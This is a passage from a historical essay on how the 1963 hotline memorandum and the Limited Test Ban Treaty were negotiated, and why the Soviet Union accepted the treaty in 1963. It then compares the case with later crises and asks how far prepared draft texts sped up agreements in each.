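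The Soviet Union took 114 days to respond, nearly half of the 235 days between the end of the crisis and the signature. Why it took so long is unclear. On Friday, 5 April 1963, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, told the committee that his government accepted the idea. It had dropped its condition that communications wait for general disarmament. The following Tuesday, Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, had their first private talk about it.

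Detailed negotiations began on 6 May and took nineteen sessions. One question was whether to install a telephone, as Gorkin had wanted, or a teletype, which prints typed messages at the other end. Time reported in April that Kennedy preferred a teletype because he feared that a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Written messages would also give each leader time to get a translation and consult advisers, and would leave an exact record of what the other side had sent. It was also hardly possible in the early 1960s to encrypt speech well enough for conversations at this level.

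Neither side wanted to reveal its best cipher equipment or how much it knew about the other's, so the negotiators did not consider the latest devices. According to Thacher, they also took care to split the costs equally.

### What the memorandum specified

Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum on 20 June. In its main text, which is only a few sentences long, the two governments agreed to set up a link "as soon as technically feasible" for use in an emergency, to keep it working continuously on their own territory, and to deliver messages promptly to their heads of government. The details are in the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963).

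| Subject | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Main circuit | A full-time telegraph circuit by cable, Washington–London–Copenhagen–Stockholm–Helsinki–Moscow, for the leaders' messages |
| Second circuit | A full-time radiotelegraph circuit, Washington–Tangier–Moscow, for the operators' own messages and as a backup |
| Language | Moscow sends in Russian and Washington in English |
| Teleprinters | Each side gives the other four sets, with tools, manuals and a year's spare parts, free of charge |
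| Encoding machines | The United States supplies four sets for the Moscow terminal, and the Soviet Union pays for them |
| Key tapes | Each side prepares the tapes for the messages it sends and delivers them through an embassy |
| Cable costs | The United States pays for Washington–London, the Soviet Union pays for Moscow–Helsinki, and they share London–Helsinki equally |
| Radio costs | Each side pays for the messages it sends |
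| Later changes | Agencies named by each government settle technical matters by mutual agreement |

Each government wrote in its own language, so the government receiving a message controlled its translation. The two governments exchanged teleprinters because Washington needed machines that could print Cyrillic and Moscow needed ones for the Latin alphabet.

The encoding machines came from a Norwegian subsidiary of the American company ITT, which sold them commercially for about $1,000 each. The sending machine combined the message with random characters from a paper tape as long as the message. The receiving machine reversed the process with an identical tape, and the operators destroyed each tape after use. This method is unbreakable if the operators follow the rules. Because it was well known and anyone could buy the machine, neither government had to reveal its own cipher methods to the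 other.

The American teleprinters left for Moscow on 13 July on the plane that carried Harriman to the test ban talks. The Soviet machines reached Washington on 20 August and, according to a press caption reproduced by the Crypto Museum, were delivered to the Pentagon on 26 August. On 30 August Washington sent the first test message, the "quick brown fox" sentence, which contains every letter of the Latin alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun.

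The negotiators had left some weaknesses in the system. The annex didn't specify where in each capital the terminals would be, and the American one was in the Pentagon. McNamara had expected it to be in the White House and discovered otherwise only in June 1967, when the Soviets sent their first real message. He then ordered the line extended to the White House. The cable was also easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer driver cut it in 1965, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. In 1971 the two governments agreed to replace it with satellite circuits, which came into operation in 1978.

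### Less groundwork than the test ban

The hotline's negotiators managed without a long-negotiated text or a study of verification. Each side could test the link by sending a message and waiting for a reply. A government that let its end fail would gain no military advantage and would lose a channel it might need. Neither country had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. A design mistake was also tolerable, because if the link failed, the leaders would be no worse off than they had been in October 1962.

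A prepared annex might have shortened the ten weeks of direct talks, which the negotiators spent on routes, machines and costs. Engineers from the two countries could have worked out these details earlier if asked. But an annex could not have shortened the wait for a Soviet answer, which was the longer delay.

The official proposals of 1962 probably helped more than Schelling's or Gorkin's efforts, since the Soviet Union had already included better communications in its own plan that July. The December paper therefore proposed separating from that plan a measure the Soviet Union had already endorsed, whereas its delegate had rejected the limited test ban. But the idea of a hotline was simple, and after the crisis both leaders would quite likely have thought of it without any earlier proposal.

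The other measures in the December paper suggest that the narrow scope mattered. They had the same sponsor as the hotline, followed the same crisis and reached the committee on the same day, but the agreement signed in June covered only the communications link. According to Miller, the two governments did not conclude an agreement on nuclear accidents until 1971. That agreement provided for using the hotline to give notice of military activities that the other side might misunderstand, such as missile launches.

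## Why a ban refused in 1962 was accepted in 1963

The Soviet Union refused a limited ban in August 1962 and accepted nearly the same Western offer in July 1963. The draft already existed in 1962, and the United States and Britain were willing to sign both times, so neither fact can explain the change. Most of the explanation must lie with Khrushchev and the events of the eleven months in between.

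### Bargaining over inspections

For much of that time Khrushchev was still trying for a comprehensive ban, and the talks were stuck on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers could not always show whether an earthquake or a bomb had caused a tremor, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. In May 1959 Khrushchev had suggested to Eisenhower that they agree on a yearly quota of visits. He gave no figure but thought that "no large number would be necessary", because the possibility of a visit would deter cheating. Burr and Montford's collection for the National Security Archive (2003) shows that senior American officials were considering 100 visits a year that June, and that McCone doubted 100 was quite enough.

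Most of the later figures come from the same collection and from Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), a history of the negotiations.

| Date | American figure (visits a year) | Soviet figure (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
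| Early 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | 0, for a limited ban | 0 |

The Americans wanted to visit the sites of about one in five unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. Their sliding scale of May 1961 allowed twelve visits a year if instruments located up to 60 sizeable tremors, plus one visit for every five tremors above that, up to a maximum of twenty. Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that June that more than three visits would be espionage, and by the end of the year he no longer accepted even three.

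The missile crisis revived the bargaining. On 19 December 1962, 52 days after the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He thought he was matching an American figure, because he understood that Dean had told Kuznetsov in October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had spoken of eight to ten. In early 1963 the formal American offer fell to seven. Kennedy was willing to go lower if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

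Neither leader had much room to compromise, even over a gap of two to four inspection visits a year. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that wanted to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In Washington, conservative Republican senators had been demanding an ironclad inspection system since the Eisenhower years, and the Joint Chiefs doubted that a ban on underground tests could be verified.

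Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections on the first day in Moscow, according to a Harriman telegram quoted by the Office of the Historian, but by then it hardly mattered.

### From the missile crisis to the offer of 2 July

Several accounts largely credit the missile crisis for the treaty. A 2020 article in The Foreign Service Journal argues that the crisis shook both leaders deeply and first moved them to pursue real nuclear arms control. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* (1981), Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, describes trust growing gradually between the two men, beginning with the peaceful end of the crisis.

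The dates support a weaker version of this claim. Khrushchev's December letter came soon enough after the crisis to suggest that the crisis made him keener on an agreement. But at that point he wanted a comprehensive ban with very few inspections. He did not publicly accept a limited ban until 2 July, 247 days after the crisis ended. If fear of war had been enough to make a limited ban acceptable to him, he could have had one in November 1962 by accepting the draft in Geneva.

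More letters followed in the spring, and in April Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow. Private citizens also carried messages. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, gives some credit for the breakthrough to Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev that April and reported back to Kennedy.

Kennedy gave his speech at American University on 10 June. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. He also announced the Moscow talks, which the three governments had therefore agreed to hold before Khrushchev heard the speech. Khrushchev's praise for it as the best statement by any president since Roosevelt dates from a conversation with Harriman on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled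 the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian. The speech probably improved the mood in which Khrushchev made his decision, but Kennedy was still calling for a comprehensive ban. Khrushchevproposed the narrower bargain three weeks later, when he said in East Berlin that he would settle for a ban that left out underground tests.

Harriman's theory that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China has gained support since 1963. Drawing on East European archives, Selvage notes in *Poland and the Sino-Soviet Rift, 1963-1965* that Khrushchev scheduled the test ban talks for mid-July, when a high-level Chinese delegation would be in Moscow to discuss the two parties' ideological quarrel. The Chinese took offense at the timing and walked out, and Beijing denounced the treaty as a "dirty fraud". Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, thought Khrushchev should have consulted Beijing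 first, although Gomułka knew the Chinese would never have agreed.

The quarrel with China only partly explains the timing. Soviet advisers had left China in 1960, and Khrushchev still refused a limited ban in 1962. But by the summer of 1963 the Soviet and Chinese governments were attacking each other in public and China was questioning their common border, so Khrushchev had less to lose with China by signing a treaty with the United States. He doesn't seem to have expected the treaty to stop the Chinese bomb. Kennedy had told Harriman to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had nuclear weapons.

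A more mundane reason was the testing schedule. In August 1962 the Soviet Union was in the middle of a series of atmospheric tests, which it finished that December. Signing the Western draft would have meant cutting the series short. By July 1963 Soviet scientists had their results, and the country gave up much less by accepting a ban on atmospheric tests. Khrushchev also had economic reasons to slow the arms race. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty partly to the shock of the crisis and partly to his political desperation, since he had to ease international tension and cut arms spending to raise Soviet living standards.

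Other historians read the treaty as a political settlement more than a response to danger. Francis Gavin, quoted by the Strauss Center (2013), calls it a way for the two governments to signal that they respected each other's status quo. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether it was a missed opportunity for détente, a broader easing of the Cold War. Seaborg's account of growing trust can be checked against what came next. If the crisis had deeply changed the two leaders' relations, one would expect more agreements to follow. But the non-aggression pact was never concluded, and talks that autumn on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had produced no treaty by the time Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. This test is not entirely fair, because Kennedy died in November 1963.

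These causes are hard to rank, partly because much of the evidence is American guesswork about Soviet motives. But the order of events suggests the crisis mattered indirectly. It probably made Khrushchev want some agreement with Kennedy. He then failed to get the comprehensive ban he preferred. His test series was finished and relations with China were already ruined, so he had few reasons left to refuse the limited ban.

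### Preparing the Senate

Kennedy also needed a treaty that the Senate would approve. On 27 May 1963, Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, a Democrat who had criticized earlier test ban proposals, introduced a resolution with 32 other senators. It urged the administration to again offer Moscow a ban on tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. The resolution was not binding, but its 34 sponsors were about half the votes a treaty would need, and the Soviets could see that support. The senators proposed this limited ban two weeks before Kennedy publicly called for a comprehensive one.

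The Joint Chiefs were more of a problem. On 9 July, two days before Harriman was due to leave, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, proposed re-examining whether an atmospheric ban was in America's interest. According to Seaborg's notes of the meeting, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy replied that the government had already taken the position that it was. McNamara advised against a formal discussion at that time, and Kennedy agreed.

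Kennedy explained himself more freely in a smaller meeting right afterwards. On a tape described in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007), he said he was content for the Chiefs to testify about the military disadvantages once the administration had presented its case. He worried that they might meet, adopt a collective position against even an atmospheric ban, and have it leak while Harriman was in Moscow. He preferred to leave them with separate opinions.

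The same worry came up at the 21 July meeting where officials reviewed the withdrawal clause. McNamara suggested a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of the ban. According to McCone's memorandum, published by the State Department, he objected that the government had already decided, and that a new appraisal would leak and make the government look unsure of its policy. McNamara withdrew the idea, and the others accepted McCone's suggestion of a paper making the case for the treaty.

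McCone then sounded out senators. Clinton Anderson backed the treaty and said that Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would too. At dinner that evening Jackson refused to commit himself, and McCone thought Jackson's anger at McNamara over a fighter aircraft contract might turn him against it. Russell eventually voted against the treaty.

Kennedy spoke to each of the Chiefs individually and met them as a group on 23 July. They made their support conditional on four safeguards, including "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing. Seaborg considered this a very large concession at the expense of disarmament. In their statement of 12 August, listed in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*, the Chiefs noted their concerns but supported ratification.

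All of these efforts except the May resolution came after Khrushchev's offer, so they cannot have caused it. They mattered because a public split in Washington that July could have wrecked the talks, and Kennedy avoided one largely by treating the limited ban as settled policy.

### Kingdon's and Adler's theories

Two theories from political science give groundwork a larger role than the story so far suggests. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why some ideas suddenly become policy in Washington after years of neglect. In his account, problems come to attention, specialists work out policies, and the political mood changes, each largely independently of the others. A policy is likely to succeed when its advocates can connect it to a recognized problem and a favorable political mood during a political window. They rarely have time to devise a policy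 after the window opens, so they use one they already have, even if they devised it for a different problem.

If Kingdon is right about 1963, someone should have worked out the limited ban earlier and for another purpose, as McCone did in January 1959. After new American data raised doubts about detecting underground explosions, he proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the governments solved the verification problem. He was worried about America's nuclear position and wanted to keep testing. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, told him the idea was politically impossible because the Soviet Union could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. By 1963 the same idea could address public alarm about fallout and get around Khrushchev's objection to inspectors. Kennedy also hoped it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

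The theory explains the timing less well. Kingdon studied American domestic policy, mainly health and transport, where one government decides. A test ban needed three governments to be willing at the same time, and the theory does not explain why Khrushchev became willing in 1963. It is also hard to tell when the window opened without looking at the date of the agreement. The crisis of October 1962 should have been an excellent opportunity for the limited ban, since a draft had already been proposed, but nothing came of it for eight months.

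Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, looks further back, at where governments' goals come from. He argues that a community of American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. They proposed that rivals could keep their nuclear weapons and still agree on limited measures to make war less likely. The American government adopted this theory as a basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries built them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles.

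Soviet negotiators didn't need American strategists to teach them the idea of a separate test ban, so Khrushchev's acceptance of one in 1963 doesn't show that the strategists' ideas had reached Moscow. Jacobson and Stein point out that until January 1959 the Soviet Union had wanted a separate ban, while the West had insisted on linking it to wider disarmament. In June 1961 Khrushchev gave Kennedy a paper that tied the ban to general and complete disarmament, but by November Moscow was again offering a separate one. Soviet negotiators seem to have taken up the idea or dropped it as it suited them.

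The evidence for Adler's argument is better on the American side. Jerome Wiesner, whom Adler counts as a member of the community, wrote in 1960 that the West had been "ultraconservative" in its demands for inspection. A few months later he became Kennedy's science adviser, and over the next two years the number of inspections the United States demanded fell from 20 to seven. Wiesner wasn't the only reason, since research on detecting tests also improved. The lower number still didn't produce a comprehensive ban. Adler's main case is a treaty signed in 1972, after the ideas had had much longer to spread.

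### The same summer without the groundwork

Suppose Khrushchev had made the same offer on 2 July 1963 and Kennedy had been just as eager to accept it, but nobody had drafted a limited ban or studied how to detect nuclear tests.

Without a draft, the delay would have been a week or two in Moscow and might have been longer in Washington. Kennedy could dismiss Taylor's request for a new study because a limited ban was already American policy. Without the earlier offers and the 1962 draft, he would have had no established position to cite, and the Chiefs would have had a good case for a review before Harriman left.

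In the spring of 1961, the new Kennedy administration tabled a comprehensive draft 88 days after its inauguration, with more than two years of negotiating records to draw on. A limited ban is far shorter and has no control organization to design, so a reasonable guess is that the review and drafting together would have taken a month or two.

The detection studies mattered less for atmospheric tests than for underground ones. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1949, and an Air Force office was responsible for tracking foreign tests. Even starting from nothing, experts could probably have settled the basic facts about atmospheric tests quickly, since those who met in Geneva in 1958 produced their whole report in less than two months. Without the studies, though, the Senate might have been harder to persuade. On 23 August 1963, during the ratification campaign,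 officials had a table of how reliably the American system could detect and identify tests. Those figures would have been much easier to attack without years of research behind them.

The greater loss would have been not knowing to leave underground tests out of the treaty. Kennedy was still asking for a comprehensive ban on 10 June. If nobody had studied underground tests, he would probably have asked Harriman to press for one in Moscow, and the two sides would have had to discover the inspection problem for themselves. But this counterfactual is uncertain, because without the expert talks Khrushchev might not have offered a limited ban. He did so partly because the bargaining over inspections had failed, and that bargaining grew out of those talks.

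A short delay could have been serious in any case. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November 1963, 120 days after the negotiators initialled the treaty. If the work had taken four months longer, Lyndon Johnson would have had to get the treaty through the Senate in an election year. Kennedy had won Senate approval with 14 votes to spare, so Johnson might well have managed it, but the Joint Chiefs would have had another winter to reconsider their support.

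## Other crises, with and without a prepared text

The 1963 Moscow talks had a ready draft, a willing Khrushchev and a narrow ban, so they can't show on their own how much the draft mattered. The nine cases below had different combinations of conditions. In four of them, governments acted within six months of a shock. In the other five, a text or a long-standing proposal was available when a shock came, but governments took years to agree or never did.

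Each agreement date is when governments adopted or announced the measure. Diplomats wrote some of the slower texts without a crisis in mind, so matching those texts to a shock takes some judgement. For each of them, the table uses an event that should have helped it.

| Measure | Shock | Date agreed | Time taken | Earlier text and its age at the shock | What governments reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
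| Nuclear accident conventions (notification and assistance) | Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 153 days | International guidelines, 15 and 27 months | Definition of a reportable accident, list of facts to send, contact points |
| Security Council Resolution 1373 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | 17 days | Terrorist financing convention, 21 months | Definition of the financing offence |
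| US and Soviet nuclear withdrawals | Failed coup in Moscow, 19–21 August 1991 | 27 September and 5 October 1991 | 37 and 45 days | No text; Soviet proposals several years old | Ideas only |
| Syrian chemical weapons framework | Sarin attack near Damascus, 21 August 2013 | 14 September 2013 | 24 days | Chemical Weapons Convention, 20 years | The whole treaty |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | June 1994 | 8 years | Safety codes and guides begun in the 1970s | General principles |
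| Nuclear terrorism convention | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 13 April 2005 | 3 years 7 months | Russian draft, over 4 years | Most of the draft, as revised by 1998 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | 10 September 1996; not in force | Nearly 34 years | Comprehensive draft of August 1962, 2 months | The central prohibition |
| Biological weapons protocol | Anthrax letters, September–October 2001 | Never | – | Complete text by the chairman of the talks, about 6 months | Nothing |
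| Fissile material cutoff | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, May 1998 | Never | – | Proposal, 41 years; no draft treaty | Nothing |

### Chernobyl: two quick conventions and a slow one

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. The Soviet government took two days to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 21 May the agency's board ordered work on two conventions, one requiring states to warn each other of accidents and the other organizing emergency help. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference approved them six weeks later. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, calls this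 a speed record for intergovernmental agreements.

Much of the content was older, and Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces it back to model assistance agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency convened new expert groups. Their guidelines on assistance came out in January 1984, and their guidelines on notification a year later. The notification guidelines came from a meeting of experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

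The text of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) clearly draws on the agency's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

| Subject | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | An actual or potential release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An accident with an actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
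| Facts to send | The facility, the nature and time of the accident, the type of release, weather and water conditions, protective measures, monitoring results, how the emergency develops and ends | The same, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Contacts | National contact points available 24 hours a day | National contact points and an IAEA focal point, available continuously |
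| Who gets the warning | Neighbouring states that have made an arrangement | Any state that may be affected, and the IAEA |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |

The assistance convention's preamble mentions its source, the IAEA's work on guidelines. The experts also had a working draft of each agreement, which the IAEA included in its published record of the negotiation.

The guidelines had left open whether the duty to report should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Most of the nuclear-armed states did not want to disclose military information about minor accidents, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the audit office of the US Congress. The experts therefore limited the duty to a list of facilities and activities such as reactors, fuel plants and waste sites. Under a separate article, states "may" report other accidents. Some governments complained that the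 convention would still permit a delay like the Soviet one, because the duty to report applies only when a release could cross a border.

The guidelines may have saved several months, more than the August 1962 draft saved in Moscow. The experts needed only 26 of the 153 days, and most of the rest was spent waiting for their meeting to start and then for the General Conference. Without an accepted list of what to report and to whom, 62 countries would have struggled to agree on two conventions in 26 days. If they had missed the September conference, the next regular one was a year away, though the board could have called another special session.

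The notification guidelines had done little to change behaviour before the accident. Soviet experts had helped to write them, but their government still kept quiet about the accident for two days. This broke no promise, because the guidelines were only advice to neighbouring states that wanted to make an arrangement.

Chernobyl also created demand for rules on how to run reactors safely, and the agency had far more text already written on this subject. By 1986 it had produced sixty codes and guides on siting, designing and operating nuclear plants. One of its expert groups proposed making some of them binding minimum rules, and the agency's director general thought this might be feasible. According to GAO, the United States and many other members objected that compulsory standards with inspections would infringe their sovereignty, cost a lot and have doubtful benefits. The existing standards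 were voluntary, and in a 1983 survey only nine governments reported that they had officially endorsed them or used them as legal requirements.

The proposal made no progress for several years. European Community members revived it in 1990, and experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 to write what became the Convention on Nuclear Safety. As the IAEA described it at the time, the convention's parties accept general safety obligations and report to meetings of their peers. They did not accept the detailed standards as law, and no inspectorate enforces the convention.

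### After 11 September 2001

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. The resolution requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them safe haven. The members had agreed on the text privately, and the meeting lasted three minutes (United Nations, 2001).

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* takes its definition of the financing offence from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism of December 1999. Both texts cover providing or collecting funds "by any means, directly or indirectly", intending them to be used for terrorism or knowing that they will be. The resolution also calls on states to join the convention as soon as possible. The IMF lists the two together among the main sources of international obligations on terrorist financing.

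The resolution left out the convention's description of a terrorist act. Governments have long disagreed about how to define terrorism, including whether it covers armed resistance and the conduct of their own armies. According to the UN's drafting history, the chairman of the 1999 working group had to make a statement about the term "armed conflict" in the convention's definition. The Security Council avoided this dispute by referring to "terrorist acts" and letting each state decide what that meant, which made agreement easier but left the obligation vaguer.

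The Council's powers probably saved more time than the borrowed wording did. The 1999 convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and by 11 September 2001 it had four. A resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member at once, without signatures or parliamentary votes, so the Council's fifteen members could impose obligations on all the others that only four states had formally accepted. The attacks also led more states to ratify the convention, which entered into force on 10 April 2002.

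The UN committee that drafted the financing convention also had a draft convention against nuclear terrorism, which Russia had proposed in early 1997. Most of the wording was settled by 1998. Like the financing convention, the draft would make certain acts crimes and require states to prosecute or extradite suspects. Demand for it should have been very high after September 2001, yet the General Assembly did not adopt it until April 2005.

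The obstacle to the nuclear terrorism convention was a clause exempting states' armed forces. Several non-aligned governments did not want the treaty to imply that a state's own use of nuclear weapons was acceptable. Nuclear-armed states would not accept a criminal law treaty that covered their armed forces. The final text keeps the exemption and adds that the convention does not address whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Negotiators could have written that addition in 1998. The attacks made governments more worried about terrorists, but did not settle a dispute about the conduct of states.

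Revising a non-binding code also took time. Governments had approved a code of conduct on the safety and security of radioactive sources in September 2000, partly in response to fatal accidents. After the September 2001 attacks, they wanted it to do more against theft and malicious use, but they didn't approve the revised code until September 2003.

### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left the Soviet Union close to breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later.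 In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed them for Russia and went somewhat further.

The two governments did not negotiate a text. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the episode the most "spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the arms race, but it also notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. So one kind of groundwork did exist. The Soviet government had made official proposals that the United States already knew, and the United States acted on them first.

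Acting without a treaty saved a great deal of time. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate, largely because it specified how to count and inspect weapons. The autumn pledges included no such rules. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", politically but not legally binding, and impossible to verify. Each president could carry out his part by giving orders to his own armed forces, and Bush did not need a Senate vote.

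Leaders can therefore act quickly without a draft when they want the same thing and are willing to rely on each other's promises. Bush also had reason to go ahead even if Gorbachev did not respond, since many of the American weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Few governments have such favorable conditions in a crisis.

### Syria and a treaty twenty years old

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid the strikes by giving up its chemical weapons, and Russia quickly took up the idea. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced an agreement in Geneva on 14 September, after nearly three days of talks, as reported in DW's *Deal struck on Syrian weapons*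 (2013).

The agreement was ambitious. It gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and the places where it made and stored them, and until the middle of 2014 to give up all its chemical weapons material and equipment. International inspectors would have an immediate right to visit "any and all sites", whereas Khrushchev had never offered more than three inspections a year.

Kerry and Lavrov could go so far in three days because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, already contained nearly everything they needed. It defined and banned the weapons and had its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It also provided for Syria's situation. The OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) relies on one paragraph of Article IV and one of Article V, which let the organization's Executive Council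 set a special schedule and stricter checks for a state that joins after the general deadline for destruction has passed. The framework based the practical plan on a "universal matrix" that the American and Russian national security councils had worked out in earlier consultations.

Syria deposited its papers for joining the convention on the day of the Geneva agreement and asked to apply it before it formally took effect for Syria on 14 October, according to the United Nations (2013). On 27 September the OPCW's council adopted the detailed decision, which OPCW (2013) called historic and which required inspections to begin on 1 October. The Security Council endorsed the decision the same day and barred Syria from developing, keeping or transferring chemical weapons, as the United Nations reported. The framework left gaps, and The Trench's annotated commentary, *Framework for Elimination of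 Syrian Chemical Weapons*, suggested that any new arrangement between the UN and the OPCW could borrow from two existing accords on investigating alleged chemical attacks.

Syria had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the twenty years it had been open, so the threat of force explains its change of mind much better than the convention's availability does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that President Bashar al-Assad could now avoid strikes only by verifiably giving up the weapons. It added that Russian support for such a plan had been hard to imagine a week earlier.

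Syria is also the clearest exception to the idea that quick agreements must be narrow. The obligations were broad, but they applied to one weak government under threat, while the two powers that wrote the framework gave up nothing. The quick agreement also did not guarantee full compliance. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, but inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and international investigators held the government responsible for new sarin attacks in 2017.

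### Three proposals that stalled

Drafts of a comprehensive and a limited test ban reached Geneva on the same day, seven weeks before the missile crisis. The limited draft became a treaty within a year, but there was no comprehensive treaty until 1996.

There were other shocks and other willing leaders during that time. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, finds the same obstacles under one American president after another. The Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, officials disagreed about whether they could detect small underground explosions, and powerful members of Congress were sceptical. In 1974 Moscow was still interested in a comprehensive ban, and India's test of a nuclear device that May might have revived the idea. But President Richard Nixon wanted something he could sign at a summit that summer, and the two governments hastily negotiated a treaty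 that only limited the size of underground tests. President Jimmy Carter later tried for a full ban but failed, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and opponents in his own government resisted.

Article I of the 1996 treaty still uses phrases from Dean's 1962 draft for the duty to prevent nuclear explosions at home and to take no part in them elsewhere. Negotiators finally agreed on a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections. India, which by then objected to the treaty, blocked it at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum descended from the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The conference decides by consensus, so other governments took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it.

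The entry-into-force rule was a worse problem. All 44 states that had significant nuclear technology at the time must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, whereas the Chernobyl notification convention needed only three states. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the test ban, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against; approval required two thirds. According to Burr, Republican opponents forced the vote before the Clinton administration had made a serious case for the treaty. Kennedy had worked harder to win over the Senate and the Joint Chiefs in 1963. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the test ban, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

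The biological weapons protocol came much closer to a finished text. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no provision for inspections. Governments began negotiating a protocol to add them in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it on 25 July. American officials argued that inspections could not reliably detect cheating, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. They also argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defence programmes.

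Less than two months later someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. A recent and detailed text was available, and the attack took place in the country whose opposition had stopped it. The American government did not reconsider. At a review conference that December it proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol, and the conference adjourned for a year. Its position was at least consistent, since inspections of other governments' facilities would not obviously have stopped a person from mailing spores. The attack made people more afraid of biological weapons, but it did not resolve the American objection to this particular treaty.

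A fissile material cutoff would end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States proposed one at the United Nations in January 1957. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) shows that President Eisenhower and his advisers liked it partly because it would preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union refused for that reason. Its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why Moscow should stop when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. Britain, still building its arsenal in 1958, would accept a cutoff only if Washington supplied the material it needed.

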